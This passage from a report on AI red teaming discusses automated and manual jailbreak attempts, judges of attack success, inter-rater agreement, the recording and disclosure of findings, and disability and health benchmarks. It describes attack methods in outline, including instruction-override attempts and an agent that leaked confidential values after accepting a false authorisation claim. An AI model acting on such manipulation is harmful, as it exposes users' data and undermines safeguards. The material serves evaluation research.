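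The success rates have a similar problem, because users chose their own method. People who write an attack program are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the success rates partly reflect the number of attempts. The researchers had to infer from users' behaviour who was using a program, and one of their rules classified sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual. Visitors who gave up after a few messages therefore lowered the success rate for manual attacks.

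Automated attacks had a higher success rate than manual ones on 25 of the 30 puzzles. One of the clearest gaps was on a chatbot connected to a database. About 22 of the 26 users automated their attacks, and half of those succeeded, while none of the few who worked manually did. Manual attacks did better on the other five puzzles, but often by a small margin or in comparison with very few programs. On one puzzle, the success rates were 41% for manual attacks and 25% for automated ones, but the 25% represents about one success among four programs.

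Mulla and colleagues conclude that programs are better at working systematically through variations, and that people sometimes have the advantage on puzzles that need a creative leap. In one of their examples, a program succeeded on its 614th attempt, and in another, a person needed 12 attempts. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence on speed is inconsistent. The paper describes programs as faster at systematic search in one passage and people as faster at it in another. It also gives an average time for solving the database puzzle by hand, although according to its own table nobody did so. I wouldn't use these results to decide which targets to give to the faster attacker.

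The puzzles also suit programs because success is unmistakable. A program's first 613 failures matter little if it gets a clear signal that the 614th attempt succeeded. Most red teaming provides no such signal. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no standard definition of how to measure success, and argues that automation should therefore complement human judgement. A program could generate thousands of stories about disabled characters overnight, but it would need a judge that recognises pity to identify the failures.

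### Disabled raters and AI raters

Phutane and colleagues compared several kinds of judge on the same 200 social media comments. They recruited 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people, each of whom rated up to ten comments for toxicity and for ableism. Four language models rated all 200 comments repeatedly, and the researchers averaged their scores. The means, on a ten-point scale, were as follows:

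| Judge | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

The three toxicity classifiers gave the ableist comments average ratings of 3.34, 3.39 and 4.03. The combined average of 2.46 in the paper's text is below all three, so it must be too low. The gap between the classifiers' ratings and those of disabled people is still large.

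Replacing disabled raters with non-disabled ones lowers the scores for ableist comments by about a point, and replacing Claude with Gemini as the judge lowers the ableism score by 2.7 points. An evaluator who wants an AI judge therefore also has to decide which model to use.

The differences can reverse the verdict on an individual comment. Disabled people gave an average toxicity score of 9.67 to a comment telling someone to consider autism a gift because it makes you smart, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Another comment pointed out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated its ableism at 1.33, but Llama gave it 6.0 and Claude 6.6. If six were the cut-off for a failure, as it was in the instruction experiment, the first comment would pass on GPT-4's score and the second would fail on Llama's and Claude's.

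A model whose average toxicity score is close to disabled people's isn't necessarily the best judge. Gemini rated ableist comments too leniently, with the lowest scores of the four models, but its scores had the strongest correlation with disabled people's (0.509), so it came closest to ranking the comments as they did. GPT-4's average was nearer to theirs, but its correlation was the weakest (0.362). A developer can partly correct for leniency by lowering the cut-off, but that doesn't fix a poor ranking.

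Some of the gap between people and models may come from their different instructions. Phutane and colleagues gave people definitions of toxicity and ableism but left them out of the models' prompts to see how the models performed without help. The study tested model versions from 2024, so its ranking of the four companies' models is out of date.

The study also compared disabled people's explanations with those of AI models. Some of the disabled raters explained their scores, and 40 other disabled people assessed 100 AI explanations of 25 comments. One comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines that are sensitive to light. Claude explained that this showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of disability". A disabled person explained that many legally blind people still have some sight. A developer could turn the second explanation into a test item or a correction, but would learn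 little from the first.

The 40 reviewers often called the AI explanations generic, clinical or judgemental. They also objected when a model made up context, as Gemini did when it read an accusation of selfishness into a comment about being happy for other people. The reviewers saw only AI explanations, and at least some knew this, so they may have rated the explanations lower because an AI wrote them. A fairer test would mix in explanations by disabled people without labelling either kind. I'd still expect reviewers to prefer the human explanation for a comment like the one about migraines, because it contains a fact that the AI explanation lacks.

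### Attributing a finding to the system

These experiments weaken conclusions drawn from totals, but a single recorded failure, such as the starvation menu, is still valid evidence. The number of successful attacks, the range of harms people name and the absence of a harm from the list depend on how the exercise was run as well as on the model. If a developer's second red team reports half as many failures as its first, the model may have improved, or the second team may have had medium-length instructions, fewer people who could program, or a more lenient judge.

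Feffer and colleagues' results show that giving two systems exactly the same exercise may not be enough for a reliable comparison. When the instructions named harm to autonomy only in broad terms, 23.8% of attacks on one of the older targets, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, succeeded, compared with 19.2% across all five models. When the instructions were most specific, the figures were 9.7% and 15.3%. An evaluator would therefore have rated this model worse than average with the broad instructions and better than average with the most specific ones, despite treating every model identically in each case.

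Evaluators therefore need to vary the exercise deliberately and see which differences between systems remain. With automated attackers, this means running several sets of instructions against every model. With people, it takes more planning. A supermarket choosing between two meal planners could show both to every focus group, in varying order, and use a different moderator's guide for half the groups. If people with diabetes object to the timing of carbohydrates in only one planner's menus, and do so under both guides, the guide probably doesn't explain the difference. If they object under only one guide, the menus may still be dangerous, but the supermarket has learned that groups using the other guide can miss the problem.

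## How findings are recorded and graded

An evaluator can compare two exercises only if the people who ran them wrote down what they did. The record should include the instructions, which Feffer and colleagues want published. It should also include the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these can change the results too.

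### What goes into an attack record

The short forms that security testers fill in are a reasonable starting point for recording findings. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) includes a form with fields for a title, the affected address, the type of flaw, its estimated severity, a brief description and the steps to reproduce it.

Recording the steps that led to a finding is enough if the same input always has the same effect. A language model may answer the same message differently each time, so its testers also need to record the settings, failed attempts and results of repeat trials, and they should keep the whole conversation. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that stores each finding with a severity level, the prompt and reply, a score for how fully the model complied, and a link to the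 full exchange.

The tester who got a starvation menu from the supermarket's meal planner might file this record, which is invented:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System | Meal planner, version 4.2, private test copy, 12 May, 14:05 to 17:40 |
| Settings | Default randomness, all guardrails on, recipe database connected, no memory of earlier conversations |
| Instructions to tester | Full text attached |
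| Goal | Obtain a week's menu below the minimum daily energy intake |
| Success rule, fixed beforehand | At least one full day below the minimum, with quantities a customer could follow |
| Attempts | 30 conversations, 1 success; all 30 saved |
| Evidence | Complete conversation; the menu appears at the nineteenth exchange |
| Repeat trials | Same customer messages sent 20 more times to version 4.2; 6 successes |
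| Severity | High, because someone with an eating disorder could follow the menu |
| Judges | The tester and a dietitian, working separately; the tester had proposed "critical" |

The one success in 30 conversations gives an idea of how hard the weakness was to find. The six successes in 20 repeats show how reliably it can be exploited once somebody knows about it, which matters more for deciding how quickly to fix it. Repeats also help the supermarket check a repair. If the true success rate is 30% and the repair changed nothing, a single repeat has a 70% chance of looking safe, while 20 repeats have less than a 0.1% chance of all looking safe.

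Testers also need to say what they count as an attempt. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which attackers saw two replies to every message and picked the more harmful one. Each message gave them two chances at a harmful reply, so their attempts aren't equivalent to those of someone using an ordinary chatbot.

### What goes into a focus group record

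A focus group leaves a recording, a transcript and the moderator's notes. The analysts add a codebook, which is a list of labels (codes) with a definition for each, and the themes into which they group the codes. They should also save the outputs that participants saw. This invented record comes from the group of people with diabetes:

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Session | Eight people with type 1 diabetes who mostly cook South Asian food at home; 12 June; 90 minutes |
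| Material shown | Four menus and two written answers from version 4.2, saved exactly as shown |
| Recording | Video, which the researchers may keep for one year |
| Transcript, minute 31 | Participant 4 says of the second menu, "I've taken my dose by then. At three o'clock I'm on the floor." |
| Moderator's note | Two people nodded. I had just asked about mealtimes, which may have prompted this. |
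| Code | "Food out of step with insulin": a participant says the timing of a meal doesn't fit a dose |
| Theme | The planner expects customers to fit their treatment around the menu |
| Other views | Participant 7 uses a pump and thinks she could manage |

The nods and the moderator's doubt about her own question wouldn't appear in a transcript of the words alone.

Analysts combine or drop many codes as they develop themes. *The experience of Anxiety for people with Parkinson's disease*, an interview study, began with about 90 codes and ended with four themes. *Health care providers' early experiences of assisted dying in Aotearoa New Zealand* describes the "audit trail" its researchers kept of their recordings, transcripts, codes, notes and developing themes. A colleague who doubts a theme can use such a trail to check the passages it came from.

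### When an attack counts as a success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judging model.

To see how much this matters, the researchers had eight automated judges grade the same replies. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and used two kinds of attack on two open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which produced 2,080 replies. One judge only searched for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every reply without one as a successful attack. Three were existing safety classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions.

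The first author also labelled the 1,040 replies to one of the attacks by hand, using a rule she had fixed in advance. For grave requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, she counted an attack as successful if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. When one model agreed to a request about bomb-making but gave a recipe for sauce, she labelled the attack a failure because the model hadn't done what it was asked to do.

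The table compares her labels with five of the eight judges:

| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Human-labelled successes missed | Extra successes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
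| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Llama-3 looks safer than Llama-2 when the HarmBench classifier grades the replies, but more dangerous when OpenAI Moderation does. The first difference could be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The second was significant, but much of it looks like grading error. OpenAI Moderation scored each reply without the request and often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also had no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses.

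Even with a single judge, the success rate can depend on the cutoff. For one set of scores on a scale of one to five, the rate was 4.6% when scores of three and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only fives did.

Large differences remained when the judge changed, and the second attack was far more successful than the first under all eight judges. Wan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting comparisons under more than one judge, along with the criterion for harm, the judge's version and instructions, and the cutoff. They also suggest checking the judge against a small sample of human labels. Their own labels came from one person, who couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false, and they don't treat those labels as the truth. The two target models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

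With agents, a tester can sometimes check the outcome directly. *GreyZone* (2026) describes an automated attacker that used an application's feedback to improve its request but never obtained the password-like credential it was after. A tester who counted every cooperative reply would have recorded this attack as a success. In another case, an agent accepted a claim of authorisation, and confidential values then crossed a boundary they should not have. An earlier request had failed, so a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have missed the leak.

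### Separate grades for the request and the reply

Models often give harmless answers to harmful requests. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 requests to seven open models. Of these requests, 53% were labelled malicious in their source datasets, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 replies complied with a malicious intent. The labels for requests and replies agreed in 50.46% of cases, hardly better than chance.

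Some of that mismatch arises because the datasets used "malicious" both for harmful instructions and for attempts to override a model's instructions. This labelling doesn't explain the differences between models as easily. Although 509 requests got a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, only 18 got one from all seven, so grading the request can't replace grading each model's reply.

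Judges sometimes need to see the message that prompted a reply before they can grade it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) judged each reply from Replika, a companion chatbot, alongside the message before it. The same kind of response could support someone with a minor worry and harm someone in acute danger.

Scale AI, which sells red teaming, grades both the user's request and the model's reply. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, by its staff members Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), explains that graders score the request before they read the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. The two scores together determine the finding's severity. Supplying a working security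 scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

Separate grades also show when a model refuses too much. Scale AI counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, but a grader who checks only for harm would pass it. WildGuardMix, a benchmark described in *PAM* (2025), likewise covers the detection of harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals separately.

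### How serious is it?

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that assessors choose from fixed descriptions of a flaw, and a formula turns their choices into a score out of ten. They can adjust the score for how much a particular organisation needs to keep its data confidential, intact and available. These criteria suit a chatbot that leaks customer records, but they can miss physical harm, such as when a supermarket's chatbot suggests a starvation menu that puts a customer in hospital without affecting the supermarket's data.

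Other schemes use criteria that fit such a case better. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a framework for deciding which cybersecurity requests a model should refuse, takes into account how likely the harm is, how far it could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much the answer would help a defender. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has experts give four scores from one to ten, for severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Keeping the scores separate is sensible because a well-known flaw can hurt people as badly as a new one, and an average would hide a severe flaw that is hard to reproduce.

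### Cohen's kappa

Two people who grade the same conversations will sometimes disagree. Suppose they judge 100 conversations and agree that 20 are harmful and 60 are harmless. They disagree on the other 20, and each rater calls ten of those harmful. Their observed agreement is 0.80.

Two raters would agree on some conversations even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often they would agree if each used every label as many times as they actually did, but at random, as *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains. Here each rater calls 30 conversations harmful and 70 harmless. By chance, both would say "harmful" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and "harmless" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58.

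κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, describes the scale's categories as arbitrary.

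The correction for chance matters most when harm is rare. If the two raters had agreed on 80 harmless conversations and no harmful ones, with their 20 disagreements split evenly as before, their agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa about −0.11. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation similarly matched the human label on 92% of the 1,040 replies but had a kappa of only 0.21. A program that labeled every reply harmless would have matched the human label on 95% of them without identifying any harmful replies.

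Researchers can also choose a statistic that makes agreement look higher. Two people checked 1,050 replies for Mishra and colleagues and agreed on 92.57% of them, although one marked 161 as harmful and the other only 103. Their kappa was 0.664, but a variant that in effect sets chance agreement at one half gave 0.851 for the same labels. Readers can work out either figure if a report gives four counts, namely how many replies both people marked harmful, how many both marked harmless, and how many each alone marked harmful.

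Low agreement between raters is an old problem in red teaming. In their 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues had attackers rate their own success from zero to four, then asked three reviewers to rate a sample of 1,000 attacks. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. The five-point scale and the attackers' self-ratings seem to explain part of the disagreement. The researchers had also deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

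High agreement wouldn't have shown that the labels were valid, because two people who lack the relevant knowledge can agree and both be wrong. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowdworkers knew enough to judge answers about weapons or chemistry. Kappa measures only reliability, so it also doesn't show how a judge's errors affect a comparison between systems.

### When analysts don't want to agree

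Some researchers use kappa for focus groups and interviews too. For *Identifying and resolving ethical challenges related to the enrollment of black individuals*, a health study, two researchers coded the data independently, reached a kappa of 0.86 and settled their remaining differences by discussion.

Users of reflexive thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed, reject this procedure because they regard a theme as an analyst's interpretation, which a second person has no reason to reproduce. In *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, a study from Jordan, a second researcher read six early transcripts so that her different readings could prompt the lead analyst to reconsider the codes and try other themes. The team didn't calculate kappa. Virginia Tech's teaching page *reflexive coding and themes* argues that kappa doesn't determine whether such an analysis is wrong or insightful.

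Suppose two analysts read the diabetes group's reaction to "proper healthy food". One labels it as offence at an insult to home cooking. The other labels it as weariness, because several participants mention doctors who told them the same thing. A team that wanted reliable codes would tighten its definitions until both analysts chose the same label. A reflexive team might conclude that the phrase hurt because participants had heard it so often in clinics, an explanation that neither label captures.

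If the supermarket plans to count disparaging answers, it needs codes that different people can apply consistently. But if it wants to understand the reaction to an answer so that it can rewrite it, forcing the analysts to agree could remove the most useful part of their findings.

A developer could still dismiss a reflexive theme as one person's opinion. Braun and Clarke's response is to call for better reporting, and their *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine* offers guidelines to replace the usual checklists, which they think don't suit the method. *Either you feel bad and stay, or you’re smart and leave*, a focus-group study of emergency staff in Stockholm, follows those guidelines and discloses that its main analyst had worked in one of the departments. The disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust her interpretation, though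 it doesn't prove that it is right. Under either approach, claims of fact need an ordinary check, such as asking a doctor whether a menu would cause low blood sugar by mid-afternoon.

### Getting a finding to someone who can fix it

In coordinated disclosure, a long-standing practice in computer security, someone who finds a flaw reports it to the affected companies so that they can fix it before attackers learn the details. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming lacks the same commitment to this practice, and that organisations should tell the red teams that test them what is happening with their reports.

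Testers under contract know where to send a finding. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that other people often don't, after comparing 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and public databases. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the reporter had accessed it and the reporter's location, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box.

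There was also little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when a flaw probably affected both companies' systems. Public collections partly fill this gap. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports of harm, and the AI Vulnerability Database catalogues failures that people submit.

Longpre and colleagues built a form, FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. It has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. Its definition of a flaw includes breaches of unwritten policies and other undesirable effects, so the supermarket's focus group could report the remark about rice and dal. The team tried early versions with security researchers who had real flaws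 to report, but hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What testers hold back

A full attack record can also serve as instructions for an attacker. FLARE-AI is therefore designed to send the full technical details to developers and only the public part to incident databases. Some evidence, such as real or AI-generated sexual images of children, is illegal even to possess. The FLARE-AI form stops reports of such evidence and directs the person to the proper authorities.

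Ganguli and colleagues published their 38,961 attacks, although they knew someone could use them to train a more harmful model. They first used a program to remove possible personal data. They found that the model had made up some of the addresses, but they couldn't easily check items such as social security numbers, so they removed those as well.

Focus group transcripts are hard to anonymise, and video is even harder. Removing Participant 4's name may not be enough if she lives in a small town where few people have type 1 diabetes and cook South Asian food. The researchers could also remove her diagnosis and the dishes she mentions, but then readers would struggle to see why the menu was dangerous for her.

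When testers withhold material, their findings are harder for outsiders to check. For example, readers who can't see the conversations behind the 139 failures from the Arlington exercise can't check the judge's grades or test a fix.

Testers can usually publish more than they do without helping an attacker. The success rule, the number of attempts, the version and the raters' four counts are rarely dangerous to publish. If the exact instructions are dangerous, testers can describe them under Feffer and colleagues' headings instead of quoting them. An independent reviewer could read the withheld material in confidence and report whether the grades are justified. The public would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer.

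### Tracing a fault after the test

Users of an online AI product often can't see which version they are using. Longpre and colleagues include an optional field for a session identifier, which lets the developer find its own log of the conversation. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* records each prompt and reply with the model's identity, the timing, any changes the software made to the prompt, and the judge's scores.

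For an agent, the log should also list its tools, accounts and network permissions. If the agent affects a computer outside the exercise, that computer's owner will want to know which session was responsible. Testers should take these settings from the running software, because the written plan may list network access as off when it was on.

Suppose the supermarket repairs its planner in version 4.3, and two months later a customer using version 4.4 receives another starvation menu. An engineer can send the tester's saved messages 20 times to each version under the logged settings. If only 4.4 produces the menu, she can undo the changes since 4.3 one at a time until the fault disappears. If both produce it, the repair probably never worked. She can make this comparison only while the old version still exists, and if the supermarket rents its model from another company, that company may already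 have withdrawn it.

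## Benchmarks built from what participants found

Sending a tester's saved messages to a new version of a product shows whether a particular fault has come back. To find out whether other models share the fault, an evaluator has to turn the finding into test items that any model can answer. OpenAI's staff did this themselves when they built an automated check for voice imitation. In some recent projects, the people affected have done much of this work, from choosing the harms to grading the answers.

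### From a remark to a scored item

The evaluator chooses a harm, writes prompts that could elicit it and defines a failing answer. People with relevant experience then check the labels, and the evaluator tests several models on the prompts. One such harm comes from the invented diabetes group, where Participant 4 said that a menu with little carbohydrate before the evening would leave her "on the floor" by three o'clock.

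The harm is low blood sugar from a menu that doesn't fit the customer's insulin. The evaluator's first prompt asks for a day of South Asian meals for someone with type 1 diabetes on fixed doses. Nobody can score the answers, because the right amount of carbohydrate depends on the doses, which the prompt doesn't give. With a dietitian's help, she adds to the prompt that the doses suit three meals of about 60 grams of carbohydrate each. An answer now fails if any meal contains less than 45 grams, and a program can check this from the ingredients.

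The evaluator then asks Participant 4, two other people on fixed doses and the dietitian to label 20 sample answers without seeing which ones the program passed. They reject two menus that it passed, because both put lunch at four o'clock. The evaluator adds a rule about mealtimes. Participant 7 was less worried about the original menu, but this doesn't contradict the item, because she uses a pump and the item applies only to people on fixed doses. The evaluator gives the prompt 20 times to each of three planners, which fail 2, 7 and 12 times.

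Stating the 60 grams makes scoring easy, but it also reveals what the planner has to get right. A real customer might never type the number. Another version of the item could leave it out and pass any planner that asks about the doses, but a person or a language model would then have to judge the replies.

### Harms that disabled people defined

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), who work at Microsoft, built *DisaBench* in a similar way to cover harms to disabled people. Their list of harms draws directly on the LaMDA focus groups that Gadiraju and colleagues held. Red teamers and disabled people also tested several models, and over 100 disabled people attended five one-hour online workshops. Five working sessions then produced twelve categories of harm. A category stayed only if it appeared in real outputs and the disabled contributors found it meaningful.

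| Group | Categories, with number of prompts |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Physical harm (10); lost social or economic opportunities (16); harm to identity, such as advice to hide a disability (23) |
| Representational harms | Dehumanisation (16); stereotyping and mocking (32); erasure (10); worse answers once a user mentions a disability (12); pity and glorification (11) |
| Behaviour reinforcement | Neurodiversity and learning (10); mental health (12) |
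| Denial of human rights | One category (11) |
| Digital strain | Output that overloads people who process information differently (12) |

Red teamers and disability specialists wrote most of the 175 prompts by hand, and a specialist revised the 26 that GPT-4o drafted. Each prompt combines one harm, one of five areas of disability and one of seven areas of life, such as work or education. Ninety-four prompts are adversarial and 81 are benign, such as a question about how a blind person can cook an egg. Benign prompts can also lead to harmful answers, such as telling the person to touch the hot pan.

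The researchers gave the prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which produced 525 prompt-and-response pairs. Four annotators, whose own experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, labelled the pairs as harmful or safe. Two of them judged each pair without knowing which model had answered. They disagreed on 143 pairs (27.2%), and a fifth person decided those.

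| Share of answers labelled harmful | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok-3 | Phi-4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 382 pairs on which both annotators agreed | 25.8% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| All 525 pairs, with disputes decided | 32.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 23.6% |

Even the benign prompts led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time. An automated moderation classifier flagged only 1% of the answers that people had labelled harmful, and a hate speech classifier flagged only 2%.

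Harm rates also differed by disability. Across all pairs, once disputed labels were decided, the rates were 37.3% for vision, 30.0% for hearing and speech, and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. The rate for vision was thus about double that for neurodiversity and learning. Kim and colleagues describe it as nearly triple, which is true only of the pairs with agreed labels (38.2% and 12.8%).

The gap appears in all three models and in nine of the ten categories that could be compared, so one odd category doesn't explain it. But the prompts about blindness and dyslexia differed in more than the disability they named, and some may have been harder to answer well. The annotators may also have contributed to the gap, because each rated harm highest in categories close to their own disability. Nobody on the team was deaf or hard of hearing. *AccessEval* (2025), a disability benchmark that relies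 on automated measures, found that hearing, speech and mobility were the worst affected. It is therefore still uncertain which group of disabled users gets the worst answers.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that four annotators can't represent the full range of disabled people's views, and that several of their results rest on few examples. All three authors were also on the annotation team, so they helped to grade a test they had designed. Their employer makes Phi-4, the model with the lowest harm rate, though hiding the models' names reduced the risk of favouritism.

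### Health questions from chatbot users in India

An evaluator can also start from the questions users want to ask, rather than from a list of harms. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) does this for health chatbots in India. The study is the pilot of Samiksha, a joint project of Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, which offers paid data work to people in low-income communities.

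Between June and August 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations working in health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The interviews produced eight topics, such as maternal health and care of older people, plus a catch-all category. Fifteen paid workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions based on their own concerns. One question, unlikely to appear in a medical exam because it involves a family conflict, asked what to do when older women at home say that a baby should breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

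The writers did not represent everyone the organisations serve. They were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had a university education, and all used chatbots regularly. The researchers' sample questions also influenced what they wrote. After seeing one about snakebite, several wrote about rat bites.

The models Sarvam-M, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B answered the questions. Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also compared the answers in pairs and recorded spoken explanations of their choices. Overall, they preferred Qwen3's answers and liked Llama's least. They found accuracy hard to judge, which matters in a health test because a clear and friendly answer can be wrong. Hamna and colleagues recommend separate criteria for experts.

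The project has since grown. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six domains, and over 100,000 human evaluations. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports over 20,000 questions in four domains, so the partners may be counting different things. The larger version includes a check by experts. The Collective Intelligence Project says their judgements matched the community's, but gives no figures.

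Larger projects usually have less time for each participant. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers wrote detailed scoring criteria with three communities in live sessions. They think that quicker forms of participation would be easier to scale, but that live discussion brought out deeper wishes about how images should represent a culture. They leave open how much of that depth a quicker method could preserve.

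### Students' own tasks and verdicts

In the *MonitrLLM* pilot, participants supplied the tasks and decided whether ChatGPT had succeeded. For two weeks, 26 students at a US university used ChatGPT as they normally would and reported conversations they considered worth reflecting on. For each one, they used a browser extension to submit a link to the whole conversation, a description, its purpose, an account of how it went and a satisfaction rating from one to five.

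The researchers analysed 194 of the 206 reports. The average rating was 4.19 out of five, but in 45 conversations (23%) the student's note or rating indicated that the goal had not been met. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation four and noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time, although nothing in the transcript indicated a failure.

Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single message. The researchers plausibly interpret long conversations as a sign of difficulty, since harder tasks may both need more messages and fail more often. The 23% failure rate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails in general, because students chose which conversations to report.

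The students had limited control because the researchers designed the form and the categories of failure. The researchers suggest that future communities decide beforehand what to measure, for instance in focus groups.

The pilot didn't produce a benchmark, because the students all asked different things, but their reports could supply test items. One student asked for 25 reputable, up-to-date sources and found only four useful. An evaluator could give several models the same request but would have to replace "useful" with criteria that others can check, such as whether each source exists and covers the topic.

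### Which parts anyone can repeat

Hamna and colleagues present their method as both community-led and scalable, which would combine the main strengths of focus groups and benchmarks. The prompts fit that description, since anyone who has them can reuse them to test next year's models.

Scoring the answers is harder to repeat. Kim and colleagues deliberately provide no automated judge, because they want people with relevant experience to do the grading. Testing another model by their procedure would therefore take 350 human labels, plus a decision on every dispute, so DisaBench isn't yet an automated benchmark by the usual definition.

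Hamna and colleagues tried two automated judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, which gave most answers nearly full marks and missed omissions and small errors that human raters penalised. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores (about 0.13) and more strongly with each other (about 0.40). Scores that barely vary tend to correlate weakly with any others, so the 0.13 alone doesn't prove that the human raters were right.

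The researchers suggest that language models do most of the ranking while people check the most important or risky decisions. But in the paired comparisons, GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M above Qwen3 and the human raters did the opposite, so people would need to check close rankings too.

An evaluator gains the most repeatability when a failure is easy to count, such as a lunch with under 45 grams of carbohydrate, and less when it is harder to count, such as pity.

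### Losing the earlier messages

A test item usually leaves out the conversation that led to the harm. Samiksha's workers also translated 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs into each language and adapted them, but the researchers didn't use these in the evaluation. Many, such as "Tell me about implants," had come from longer exchanges and made little sense alone.

The civil-society organisations had also said that a good health chatbot should begin by asking for missing details. The pilot scored single replies, and none of its four criteria directly rewarded a model for asking. To address this, Hamna and colleagues had writers put the necessary context into each question. They plan to have workers expand questions from the logs in the same way. Adding this context makes the questions answerable but, like the 60 grams in the diabetes item, removes a difficulty that real users face.

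MonitrLLM preserves the whole conversation, but an evaluator can't simply replay it on another model. If the new model answers the first message differently, the student's second message may no longer make sense. LaMDA made its claim about Tom and basketball in reply to a question about a story it had told, so another model would need to tell a similar story before anyone could ask the same question.

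### One label for several opinions

In DisaBench, the fifth rater set the final label for the 143 most disputed answers, marking 57 as harmful and 86 as safe. This rater had red teaming expertise but lacked the lived experience of disability that the project was meant to bring in, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category.

Pity, one of the main discoveries of the LaMDA focus groups, was especially hard to turn into a benchmark category. Agreement between annotators was very low (kappa = 0.09), though this figure is imprecise because the category has just 33 answers. Even so, a model's score for pity may depend heavily on which two people graded its answers.

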